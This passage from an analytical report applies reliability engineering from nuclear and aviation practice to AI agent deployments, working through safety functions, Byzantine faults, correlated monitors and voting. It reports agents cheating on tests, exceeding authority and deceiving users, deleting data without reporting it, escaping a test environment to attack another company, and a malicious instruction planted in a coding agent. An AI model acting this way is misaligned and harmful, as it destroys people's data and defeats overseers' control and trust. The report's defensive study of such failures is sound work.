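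Nuclear analysts limit this freedom by fixing the boundaries of components before they collect failure data. Idaho National Laboratory's *System and Component Descriptions, Boundaries, and Failure Modes* does this for the NRC's data on common-cause failures. It treats an emergency diesel generator as one "super component", which includes the engine, the electrical generator, the output breaker, and the lubrication, starting-air and fuel systems. The boundary excludes room cooling and the wider water system that carries heat away. A broken fuel pump therefore counts against the generator at every plant, and no plant can improve its generators' record by listing the pump separately.

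The laboratory's treatment of shared parts is especially useful for AI. The boundary of a containment spray pump, which sprays water inside the reactor building after an accident, includes the sensors needed to run that pump but excludes any sensor that also affects other components. A sensor that starts two pumps is therefore a separate item, and an analyst who removes it will see both pumps fail.

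On the same principle, a system prompt that only the reviewer uses would be part of the reviewer, but weights that the reviewer shares with the planning model would be a separate component. The smaller deployment would then fail the test, because a flaw in the weights could lead one copy to propose a harmful change and the other to accept it. Adding more reviewers with the same weights would not help. A reviewer built on another model could receive credit on the same terms as in aviation, if there were evidence that the two models fail independently. This seems a better rule than either extreme.

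Shared staff need similar treatment. The laboratory counts a staff error that disables more than one generator as a common-cause failure, even if no equipment malfunctions. A comparable error at the electricity operator would be an administrator entering the same wrong setting in both the gateway and the rollback system.

Diesel generators are broadly similar from plant to plant, so fixed boundaries are easier to write for them. Agent deployments vary more, and one company's gateway may do a job that another company's orchestration software does. A rule for agents would probably have to define components by what they do, such as holding a credential or approving an action, rather than by product name.

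### Where the deployment ends

When deciding what a deployment includes, it is safer to trace each path back from the harm and include everything whose failure could contribute than to go by ownership. The electricity operator does not own the supplier's cloud or the vendor's update service, but a failure in either could weaken several safeguards at once. The analyst will have to stop tracing somewhere, and should record what the analysis assumes will work, such as the method for checking the vendor's signatures.

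Lu and Bengio call the boundary "relative", because a system that engineers have assured as a whole can become one component of a larger system. The boundary matters to the electricity operator, whose grid must survive the loss of any one line or transformer under the N-1 rule. An agent that installed the same faulty change at twenty substations could disable many lines and transformers at once. The agent might be a single item in the operator's software inventory, but the grid could not withstand its failure as it would the loss of one line.

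### What fault records and ingredient lists add

Two newer kinds of record can help analysts fill in the list. One is the fault taxonomy, which sorts observed faults by where they arise. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects into 34 types. The largest group, 155 faults, concerned the surrounding infrastructure, such as software libraries and error handling. Another 86 concerned the agent's reasoning and control, 67 its context and memory, and 62 its tools.

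These counts suggest that an analyst who studies only the model will miss many of the ways agents break. A common root cause was dependency drift, in which an outside library changes and the agent's software no longer works with it. If the operator's gateway and rollback system both used that library, the library would belong in the table as another shared cause. The researchers also found 47 faults in failure handling and code robustness, some of which let software continue after an error without reporting it.

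However, the counts do not show how often each component fails, because they come from issues that developers had already closed and fixes they had accepted, with no record of how much anyone had used the software. Many of the faults stopped a program from installing or running, which is rarely dangerous. Some of the developers the researchers surveyed also asked for better coverage of coordination between agents.

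The other record is the software bill of materials, which the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) compares to an ingredients list. In May 2026, cyber security agencies in the G7 countries published voluntary guidance on what such a list should contain for AI systems. According to SecurityWeek, the guidance's seven headings are metadata, models, performance indicators, infrastructure, security properties, system-level properties and datasets.

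A bill of materials could show the electricity operator that its planner and reviewer run the same model version, or that two supposedly separate products include the same library. This would make it harder for a supplier to present two copies as independent safeguards. But a bill of materials only lists components, and the most serious weakness in the example came from how the operator had assigned access. To find that weakness, the operator would also need a record of who holds each credential, what the credential can change, and which staff can alter each safeguard.

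## What counts as a failure, and how does a compromised component differ from a broken one?

After listing the components and the access each one has, an analyst decides what the deployment must always do or prevent. That decision largely determines what counts as a failure. A monitor that reliably blocks harmful commands but writes clumsy explanations has not failed for the purposes of this analysis.

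Failure would be hard to define by outputs alone. Mirto and colleagues point out that an agent's goals are often incomplete and depend on context, as with an instruction to "escalate appropriately", so nobody can write down every correct output in advance. It is easier to say which effects on the world the deployment must prevent.

### What must stay safe

Four safety functions would probably cover most of the catastrophes that an agent with tools could cause:

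- No agent takes an irreversible, high-consequence action without valid authority.
- No agent gains, creates or passes on access beyond what its operators have granted.
- The operators can stop every agent within a stated time.
- The operators can restore whatever the agents have changed, also within a stated time.

The list is close to Carlucci and colleagues' definition of loss of control.

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo it before serious harm occurs. Sending confidential records to an outsider is therefore irreversible, even though it deletes nothing. An action has valid authority if someone entitled to approve it has approved that exact action and the approval is still in force, so permission to update one substation does not cover updating twenty. When agents delegate work to each other, Pan and colleagues recommend checking each consequential action against the original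 authorisation, because its limits may have become unclear as agents passed along a summary of it.

Access needs its own entry because a small breach can later defeat the other functions. For example, an agent that creates a second account for itself may keep working after operators disable the first. The time limits for stopping and restoring depend on the work. A few minutes might be acceptable for an agent that edits documents, but not for one that can open circuit breakers.

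### Different thresholds for errors and catastrophes

Most of what goes wrong with agents threatens none of these functions. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public user reports of agents misbehaving. The project rated about 79% as negligible or minor, meaning no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 121 (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people choose what to post, so these are not failure rates. But the pattern is plausible, and Pan and colleagues also describe agent failures as mostly benign with a few catastrophes.

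A company can set an acceptable rate for the benign failures. It might accept that an agent gets 2% of invoices wrong, because staff will find and correct the errors, but it could not reasonably accept a 2% rate of destroying customer records.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran into this problem when they combined several measures of reliability into one score for each of 15 models. They left safety out of the combined score, because an average can hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. They report safety separately, as

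$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}],$$

where a violation breaks a rule such as a ban on destructive operations, and severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

However, this score is still an average. An agent scores 0.99 whether it commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks, which would be a nuisance, or a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks, which might ruin the company. It therefore seems better to set a maximum rate for task errors and to apply the single-failure criterion to the four safety functions.

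### Five ways a component can fail

In the simplest failure, an expected message never arrives. For example, a monitor crashes and returns no verdict, or a stop command never reaches the agent. The rest of the deployment can usually detect this by setting a deadline, and it can treat a missing verdict as a refusal.

The opposite failure is spurious action, in which a component acts when it should not. Rabanser and colleagues mention a 2025 case in which OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, made an unauthorised purchase without the user's confirmation. Safeguards can act spuriously too. If the electricity operator's rollback system restored old software for no reason, it might reopen a security hole that the latest update had closed.

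An output can also be well formed but wrong. Suppose the planning model writes a valid command that names the wrong substation. If that substation is also on the approved list, the permission check will allow the command. To catch this error, another component needs its own information about which substation the engineer meant.

Latent failures are familiar from aviation, but they can be harder to find in a deployment that uses AI models as safeguards. An ordinary example is a backup that nobody has tried to restore. A less obvious one is a monitor that no longer detects some harmful commands after its supplier updates the model. The monitor still runs and responds promptly, so only a test with harmful commands would reveal the problem.

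Finally, one failure can trigger others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When the agents worked in networks of 256, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty shared record, compared with 32% of those that had seen no submissions.

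Catching a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. A monitor that blocks a bad action but leaves it visible to other agents may therefore stop the action without containing the failure. Under the definition of a single failure, the analyst should count the agents that copy the action as part of the same failure. Vaid's experiments make it hard to assume that one agent's misbehaviour will stay with that agent, though they do not show that agents would copy a much more serious action, such as destroying a database, as readily as they copy cheating on a test.

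### What changes when a component is compromised

How and when a broken component fails doesn't depend on what else is happening. An adversary can choose which component to attack, when to act and what the component then does. This makes most calculations based on random failures misleading.

Suppose a monitor is down for one hour in every 1,000, and an agent issues a harmful command by accident about once in 10,000 hours. If the two events are unrelated, we can multiply their rates, so they coincide about once in 10 million hours. Aircraft makers use the same multiplication for hidden failures. But if an attacker controls the agent and can tell when the monitor is down, the attacker only has to wait for the next outage, which should come within about six weeks.

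Detection rates have the same weakness. A monitor that catches 99% of accidental mistakes may catch none of the commands from an attacker who has found wording that it misses. Attackers can also keep trying. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to break AI models' safeguards. In a November 2026 competition listed in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, participants succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant of 24 models and in 11.4% against the least resistant. Even at 0.3%, about 230 independent attempts would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once, and a real attacker would learn from each failure. A low average success rate per attempt is therefore not very reassuring unless something limits the number of attempts.

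A compromised component can also do harm through its connections. A broken document store might return the wrong page, but a compromised one can return a page written to mislead several components together. The analyst therefore has to list everything the component can reach, including the people who read its messages, and assume an attacker will use that access in the most harmful way. Permissions still limit what the component can do directly, so an attacker who controls a tool that can only read documents cannot use it to install software.

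### Byzantine faults

Computer scientists have studied components like this since the early 1980s. They call a fault Byzantine if the faulty component can behave in any way, including sending different messages to different recipients. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. In their story, generals surrounding a city must agree by messenger on whether to attack, but some of them are traitors.

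The paper proves that the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal. With $f$ traitors, the total number of generals $n$ must satisfy

$$n \geq 3f + 1,$$

so withstanding one traitor takes four generals.

To see why three are too few, suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they received. A loyal lieutenant has an order to attack, but the other reports an order to retreat. Either the commander sent conflicting orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the loyal lieutenant sees the same messages in both cases. With a third lieutenant, each can follow the majority among the order he received and the two orders the others report. If one lieutenant is the traitor, the two loyal ones still have a majority for the commander's real order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants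 honestly pass on what they received, so they see the same three orders and reach the same decision.

The result assumes that messages arrive unaltered, that recipients know who sent them, and that everyone can tell when a message is missing. If the generals can also add signatures that nobody can forge, the paper shows that the loyal ones can agree despite any number of traitors, because a lieutenant can no longer misreport the commander's order. Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1988 that the $3f + 1$ requirement returns, even with signatures, if there is no known limit on how long messages can take.

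The theorem concerns components that must agree without a central component they can all trust, so not every AI deployment needs four reviewers. Most agent deployments have a gateway that collects the verdicts. If the gateway works and every reviewer sees the same package, three reviewers and a majority vote can withstand one compromised reviewer. Two are enough to block a harmful change if both must approve it, although a compromised reviewer could then also block every useful change. But the gateway is also a component, and under the criterion, the analyst cannot assume that it always works. The operator could add a safeguard outside the gateway's control, or use several gateways that must agree, and the theorem would then apply to those gateways.

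Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. If three honest reviewers all misread the same package, a perfect protocol will only ensure that they agree on the mistake. The theorem also assumes that at most $f$ components are compromised at once, so it would offer no protection if one document misled every copy of a model.

### A misaligned model as a compromised component

A misaligned model pursues aims its operators did not intend. Researchers disagree about how far current models fit this description, and a model that behaves well in tests might behave differently elsewhere. The analyst can apply the criterion without settling this question, by assuming that the model takes the most harmful action open to it and then checking whether the other components still protect each safety function. Nuclear designers similarly assume a pump failure without first having to show that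 the pump is defective.

The analysis is also the same if the model is well-meaning but an attacker has misled it with a planted document. In both cases the gateway receives a harmful package from a component with valid access. To handle this uncertainty, Pan and colleagues suggest specifying the agent's job as carefully as one would for a junior operator, but restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted service account. They accept that training a model to follow good principles may help, but they do not count it as the control.

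This assumption may not hold for a sufficiently capable model, which could talk the approver into anything or find a flaw in the gateway's software. The analyst therefore has to judge what the model can do, and revise that judgement as models improve. However, testing whether a model can deceive a reviewer is usually easier than establishing whether it would try to.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived people. In five cases the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is a reason to give logs and monitors some credit against current models. But the catalogue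 contains only incidents that somebody noticed, so an agent that successfully erased the evidence would not appear in it.

### How often models cheat in tests

The criterion applies to a model failure only if that failure is credible. Results that Gray Swan published in December 2026 give good reason to treat cheating by a model as a credible failure. Its test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, the rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

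Cheating in this test includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Some cases are close to the safety functions. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Even the best score is high by the standards of safety engineering. An agent that faced one such temptation a day and cheated 0.8% of the time would cheat about three times a year. But the estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

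Gray Swan chose scenarios that give agents an opportunity to cheat, so the percentages don't measure how often agents cheat in everyday work, let alone how often they cause catastrophes. The averages can hide concentrated weaknesses, since a model that cheated in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%. The test also doesn't measure whether a monitor would have stopped the agent, or how the agent behaves under attack. The newest Gemini models were among the strongest on a separate test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside material, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had cheated less in Gray Swan's test. A low cheating score is therefore weak evidence that a model would be hard to compromise. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself.

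What counts as cheating is sometimes unclear. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) gave an OpenAI model a chess task described as a test of "your ability", and the model used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a file defining "your ability" as the model's own reasoning, the model used the program in none of five attempts. Some measured cheating may therefore be a reasonable reading of vague instructions. Other measurements are probably too low. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats the cheating figures in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads the transcripts may miss some cases.

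For the criterion, an agent's reasons matter less than the effect of its actions. If an agent deletes another team's file, the team loses the file even if the agent misunderstood its instructions. Such behaviour is not always confined to tests. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cyber security benchmark escaped their offline test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

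### A malfunctioning agent deletes a company's database

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jeremy Crane, said that a single call to the cloud provider, Railway, removed the database and its volume-level backups (Computing, *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*). The outage lasted 30 hours.

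One spurious action by the agent was enough to wipe the database, because no other component had to fail. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that the backups sat on the same storage volume as the live data, Railway's API carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, and an access token with broad permissions let the agent reach the live system from a test environment. Crane considered these arrangements more important than the model's decision. A single-failure analysis would support that view, because it starts by assuming that the agent might issue this command.

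Railway had safeguards, but mostly on the routes that people use. Someone who deletes a project or volume through the dashboard can undo it within 48 hours, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained on the company's blog. The agent bypassed the dashboard. Until that week, the same deletion through the programming interface was immediate and irreversible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

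Railway contained the damage by recovering the data, apparently in full, a few days later. PocketOS could hardly have counted on this, because Railway at first indicated that it could not recover anything. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface. The delay should work well against a malfunctioning agent, because people quickly notice that a live database has disappeared. It would give less protection against an attacker with the same token, who could delete records that nobody was likely to look at for a week.

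### An attacker changes a coding agent at its source

In July 2025, an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding agent installed as a code editor extension. Amazon Web Services said in a security bulletin that an access token in its build system had overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's automated process included it in an official release. The instructions told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

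The token alone was enough to get the instructions to users. Customers had done nothing wrong, and checking that the release came from Amazon would not have helped them, because Amazon did release it. In a customer's own analysis, the compromised component is the update channel, which could have changed every copy of the agent in the customer's company at about the same time.

According to Amazon, the code the attacker added had a syntax error that kept it from running, and no customer's systems were affected. Amazon then revoked the credentials, removed the code and released a clean version. An analyst could not count the syntax error as a safeguard, so a deployment that relied on this agent would fail the criterion unless something else protected the customer's data. Backups would have protected it only if the agent had no credentials that could delete them.

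## How much protection do several safeguards add when their failures are correlated?

Companies worried about a compromised agent often add another safeguard, such as a second monitor, an approval step or a backup. The protection this adds depends on how often the new safeguard fails in the same cases as the existing ones.

### The argument for defence in depth

No known safeguard for AI is reliable enough to use alone against a catastrophe. Dung and Mai (2026) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that people can still trick language models into ignoring their safety training, despite large efforts to prevent it. They doubt that any single technique could be reliable enough, partly because every technique relies on fallible people and hardware.

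Several mediocre safeguards could be very reliable together. Suppose a company has ten, each of which fails 10% of the time, and harm occurs only if all ten fail at once. If the failures are independent, this happens once in ten billion cases. The company doesn't need to know which of the ten will work in a given case.

Independence would also greatly reduce the number of tests needed. To be 95% confident that a monitor misses fewer than one in a million harmful commands, a company would have to try about three million of them without a single miss. Showing that a monitor misses fewer than one in a thousand takes only about 3,000 tests. If two such monitors' misses were independent, together they would reach the one-in-a-million target with a total of about 6,000 tests.

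According to Dung and Mai, OpenAI lists defence in depth among the core principles of its approach to safety, and Google DeepMind cites it in its plans for preventing misuse. But people rarely quantify the benefit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

Suppose ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection. Even a much weaker correlation greatly reduces the protection they provide. Suppose instead that the safeguards can fail only under a shared condition, which holds in one case out of eight, and that each then fails 80% of the time, independently of the others. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, but all ten fail together in about 1.3% of cases, over a hundred million times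 more often than if their failures were fully independent.

### What alignment techniques have in common

Dung and Mai looked for shared conditions of this kind among seven AI safety techniques. Three train a model on feedback, one using feedback from people, one from another AI, and one from a supervisor weaker than the model (weak-to-strong generalisation). In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that are associated with traits such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts that weaker AIs can do, and developers train a stronger AI on the results.

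They then asked which of seven conditions could defeat each technique.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; debate unclear |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
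| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging a piece of work is no easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

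The three feedback methods are the easiest to adopt, but five of the seven conditions could each make all three fail. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these methods alone is risky. They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because the two have mostly different weaknesses, although nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

The analysis is theoretical and is presented as exploratory. It counts any condition that gives a technique a "non-negligible" chance of failing as a weakness, so two techniques could share a weakness and still rarely fail together. Some of the judgements are also unsettled. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, while the text treats it as prone to both. The comparison provides better evidence against assuming independence by default than about how strong the correlations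 are.

It also leaves out monitors and approval steps, which matter more for a single-failure criterion. Most of the seven techniques shape the model itself, so an analyst who assumes that the model is compromised has already assumed that all the techniques used to train it failed. The remaining question is whether the safeguards around the model fail too.

### The probability that two safeguards fail together

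For two safeguards, a short formula gives the answer. Let $E_1$ equal 1 if the first safeguard misses a harmful command and 0 if it catches it, and define $E_2$ in the same way for the second. Their miss rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$. Both miss when $E_1E_2 = 1$, so the covariance of $E_1$ and $E_2$ is the probability that both miss, minus $p_1p_2$. The correlation $\rho$ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are $\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$ and $\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$. Rearranging gives

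$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to study two models that judge the same claims. The first term is what independence would give, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. Two safeguards also can't both miss a command more often than the better one misses it alone, so

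$$P(\text{both miss}) \leq \min(p_1, p_2).$$

Take a monitor that misses 10% of harmful commands and an approver who misses 5%.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Both miss | Share of the approver's misses that the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uncorrelated) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible) | 5% | 0% |

The monitor misses more commands than the approver does, so their misses cannot match exactly and the correlation cannot reach 1. Its maximum is 0.69. At that level, the monitor adds no protection because it misses every command the approver misses, plus an equal number that the approver catches.

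Correlation matters most when the safeguards rarely miss. If two safeguards have the same miss rate $p$ and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the probability that the second misses a command the first missed is $p + \rho(1-p)$, which is never less than $\rho$. At a correlation of 0.3, a second safeguard of equal quality therefore reduces misses by at most a factor of about 3.3, however accurate the two are. Two monitors that each miss 1% of commands would both miss about one in 330, compared with one in 10,000 if their misses were independent.

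Gorbett and colleagues note that the correlation term is often small compared with the independent one, which is true of checkers that make many mistakes. But with a correlation of 0.3 and equal miss rates, the correlation term is larger when each checker misses less than about 23% of cases. Safeguards against catastrophe should have miss rates well below that.

The formula averages over a particular mix of commands, so a low correlation measured on ordinary mistakes is weak evidence that the correlation will be low when an attacker chooses the commands.

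### Why separately built safeguards still fail together

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee (1985) assumed perfectly separate teams and found that their programs would still not fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so the programs would tend to fail together on the hard ones.

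Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input $x$. Two separate teams both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all the inputs that the programs will meet gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail as well.

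The same reasoning applies to monitors. Suppose 90% of harmful commands are easy to recognise and each monitor misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each monitor misses 41%. Each monitor then misses 5% overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.25% of harmful commands. Instead, both miss about 1.7%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.3. This correlation arises even though neither monitor influences the other, and they need not share training data or software.

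Eckhardt and Lee worked through an example in which a single program fails about once in 5,000 runs. For a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion runs, five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but seventeen are needed in their model. Eckhardt and Lee considered their assumption about how difficulty varies across inputs reasonable but had no real data on it, so the exact numbers are only illustrative.

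They also found that adding voters can make a majority vote worse. On an input that 60% of programs get wrong, a single program fails 60% of the time, but a majority vote among three fails about 65% of the time, and the failure rate keeps rising as more programs are added. If most monitors misjudge some kind of harmful command, a larger panel is more likely to approve it.

A later model by Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller gives more reason for hope. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that if two teams have to use different methods, what is hard for one may be easy for the other. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance between two difficulty functions, which is smaller if different inputs are hard for each method, and could be negative. But they knew of no way to justify assuming a negative value in a real project, and concluded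 that developers have to measure how far two versions fail together.

In a well-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed together clearly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Groups of three that voted on the answer were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so a buyer could not have used the average to judge whether a particular group was safe.

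An AI agent's actions are often hard to judge because information is missing. Suppose a command looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that a certain server supports a hospital. Every monitor that lacks this fact will have trouble recognizing the danger, whoever built it. Giving one monitor different information may therefore reduce the overlap in their failures more than buying it from a different supplier.

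### The share of failures with a common cause

Reliability engineers often use a simpler measure called the beta factor, written $\beta$, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause and disable its backups too. If each of $k$ identical safeguards fails with probability $p$, the probability that all of them fail is approximately

$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^k.$$

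With $p$ at 1% and $\beta$ at 5%, a second safeguard reduces the failure probability from 1% to about 0.06%. A third reduces it to about 0.05%, and further safeguards barely change it because the common cause alone accounts for 0.05%. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes layered controls for generative AI, includes a proof that, in general, adding layers cannot push the provable probability that all layers miss at once below the part due to a common cause. For two safeguards that rarely fail, $\beta$ nearly equals the correlation $\rho$.

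Even a small beta factor can matter. American nuclear analysts estimate a closely related ratio from plant records. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that for one type of pump failure, about 1% of failures in a pair of pumps disable both. If each pump fails once in 100 demands, a 1% beta factor means that a shared cause disables both pumps about as often as they would fail together by coincidence.

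The share also depends on the cause. For the same type of pump failure, it was about 3.5% when the cause was environmental, such as heat or debris. The share probably varies by cause for AI agents too. A random slip by one model might rarely affect its monitor, but a misleading document that both read might often do so.

These estimates rest on very few events. Ma and colleagues count 25 complete common-cause failures in American plants from 1997 to 2001 and only two from 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for safety, but it leaves less data for the next estimate. Companies that run AI agents have no comparable record, so a beta factor for an AI deployment would mostly be an assumption. Varying it would still show how much the conclusion depends on it.

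### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Some companies let several models vote. To see what correlation does to a panel, suppose $k$ voters make errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big(1 + (k-1)\rho\big).$$

Independent voters would have a variance of $\sigma^2/k$, so the panel is as informative as a smaller panel of independent voters whose number is

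$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

At a correlation of 0.3, three voters are equivalent to about 1.9 independent votes and ten to about 2.7. No panel, however large, can be equivalent to more than $1/\rho$ independent votes, or about 3.3 at this correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families and found that they were equivalent to about two independent votes.

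The number of votes a panel is worth does not settle whether the panel is worth having. In Kohli's tests, the best single model did about as well as the panel or better. But *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 model configurations that was worth only about 2.6 votes and still beat each of its members. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula measures how much noise averaging removes. A company that wants to prevent catastrophes needs to know instead how often all the safeguards miss the same command.

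*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) uses a count that fits this purpose better, the number of independent monitors that would provide the same protection. In Yang's tests, two AI judges each missed 10.5% of harmful actions, and both missed the same 5.2%. Solving $0.105^n = 0.052$ gives $n \approx 1.3$, so the pair provided as much protection as 1.3 independent monitors of that quality. The count was about two for one judge combined with a set of fixed rules.

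### Majority voting and the component that counts the votes

Most calculations about panels also assume that the combiner never fails. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, drop that assumption. If the combiner fails with probability $\theta_V$ and enough voters fail to produce a wrong result with probability $\Phi$, the whole system fails with probability

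$$\theta_{\text{sys}} = \theta_V + (1-\theta_V)\,\Phi.$$

Adding voters can reduce $\Phi$ but not $\theta_V$, so the system fails at least as often as its combiner. If the combiner fails once in 100 decisions, the system is at most 99% reliable, even if every voter is perfect.

One test of majority voting used a program that reads official web pages about chemicals and extracts each chemical's hazard statements. Three models read the same saved pages, and the vote kept each statement that at least two of them reported. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the official list exactly. The estimated failure rates below assume that 80% of the chemicals have more than one hazard statement.

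| System | Failures in tests | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote of all three | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 mistakes that individual models made, but it didn't clearly beat GPT-5-mini alone. The main benefit of voting was protection against relying on a weak model. That protection is much more valuable to a company that doesn't know which model will do best on its own work.

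The vote's only failure came from how it handled a missing answer. A server error had removed Gemini's reply, so the other two models had to agree on every statement, and one of them left a statement out. Tunctürk and colleagues also estimated, from the models' separate results, that with a worse combiner that failed in 5% of cases, the vote would fail in 8.3% to 10.8% of cases, hardly better than Gemini alone.

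The test covered only nine chemicals, not chosen at random, and each model read every page ten times. Repeated readings of the same page are not independent tests, and all of Gemini's failures came from a single chemical. When the researchers counted chemicals instead of readings, the estimates were too uncertain to show a difference between the vote and the best model. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about these models, but the limit set by the combiner follows from the formula and does not depend on the sample.

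A deployment with nine monitors and one combiner still fails the single-failure criterion if the combiner can release a harmful command by itself and nothing downstream would stop the harm. Testing the combiner thoroughly, including what it does when a monitor is unavailable, makes its failure less likely but doesn't remove the single point of failure.

A company can do without a combiner if any one monitor may veto a command. It can put two gates in a row on separate machines, each of which passes a command only after its own monitor approves it. No component then collects the verdicts, and a faulty gate can't let through a command that the other gate blocks. A majority vote still needs a combiner to count the votes.

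A veto also catches more harmful commands than a majority vote. If three independent monitors each miss 10% of harmful commands, 0.1% get through when any monitor can block a command, compared with 2.8% when blocking takes a majority. But a veto also causes more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly objects to 2% of harmless commands, the veto rule stops about 6% of them, compared with about 0.1% under a majority vote. The delay is probably worth it for rare, irreversible actions, but it might make an agent that issues thousands of routine commands a day unusable.

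### When another safeguard helps

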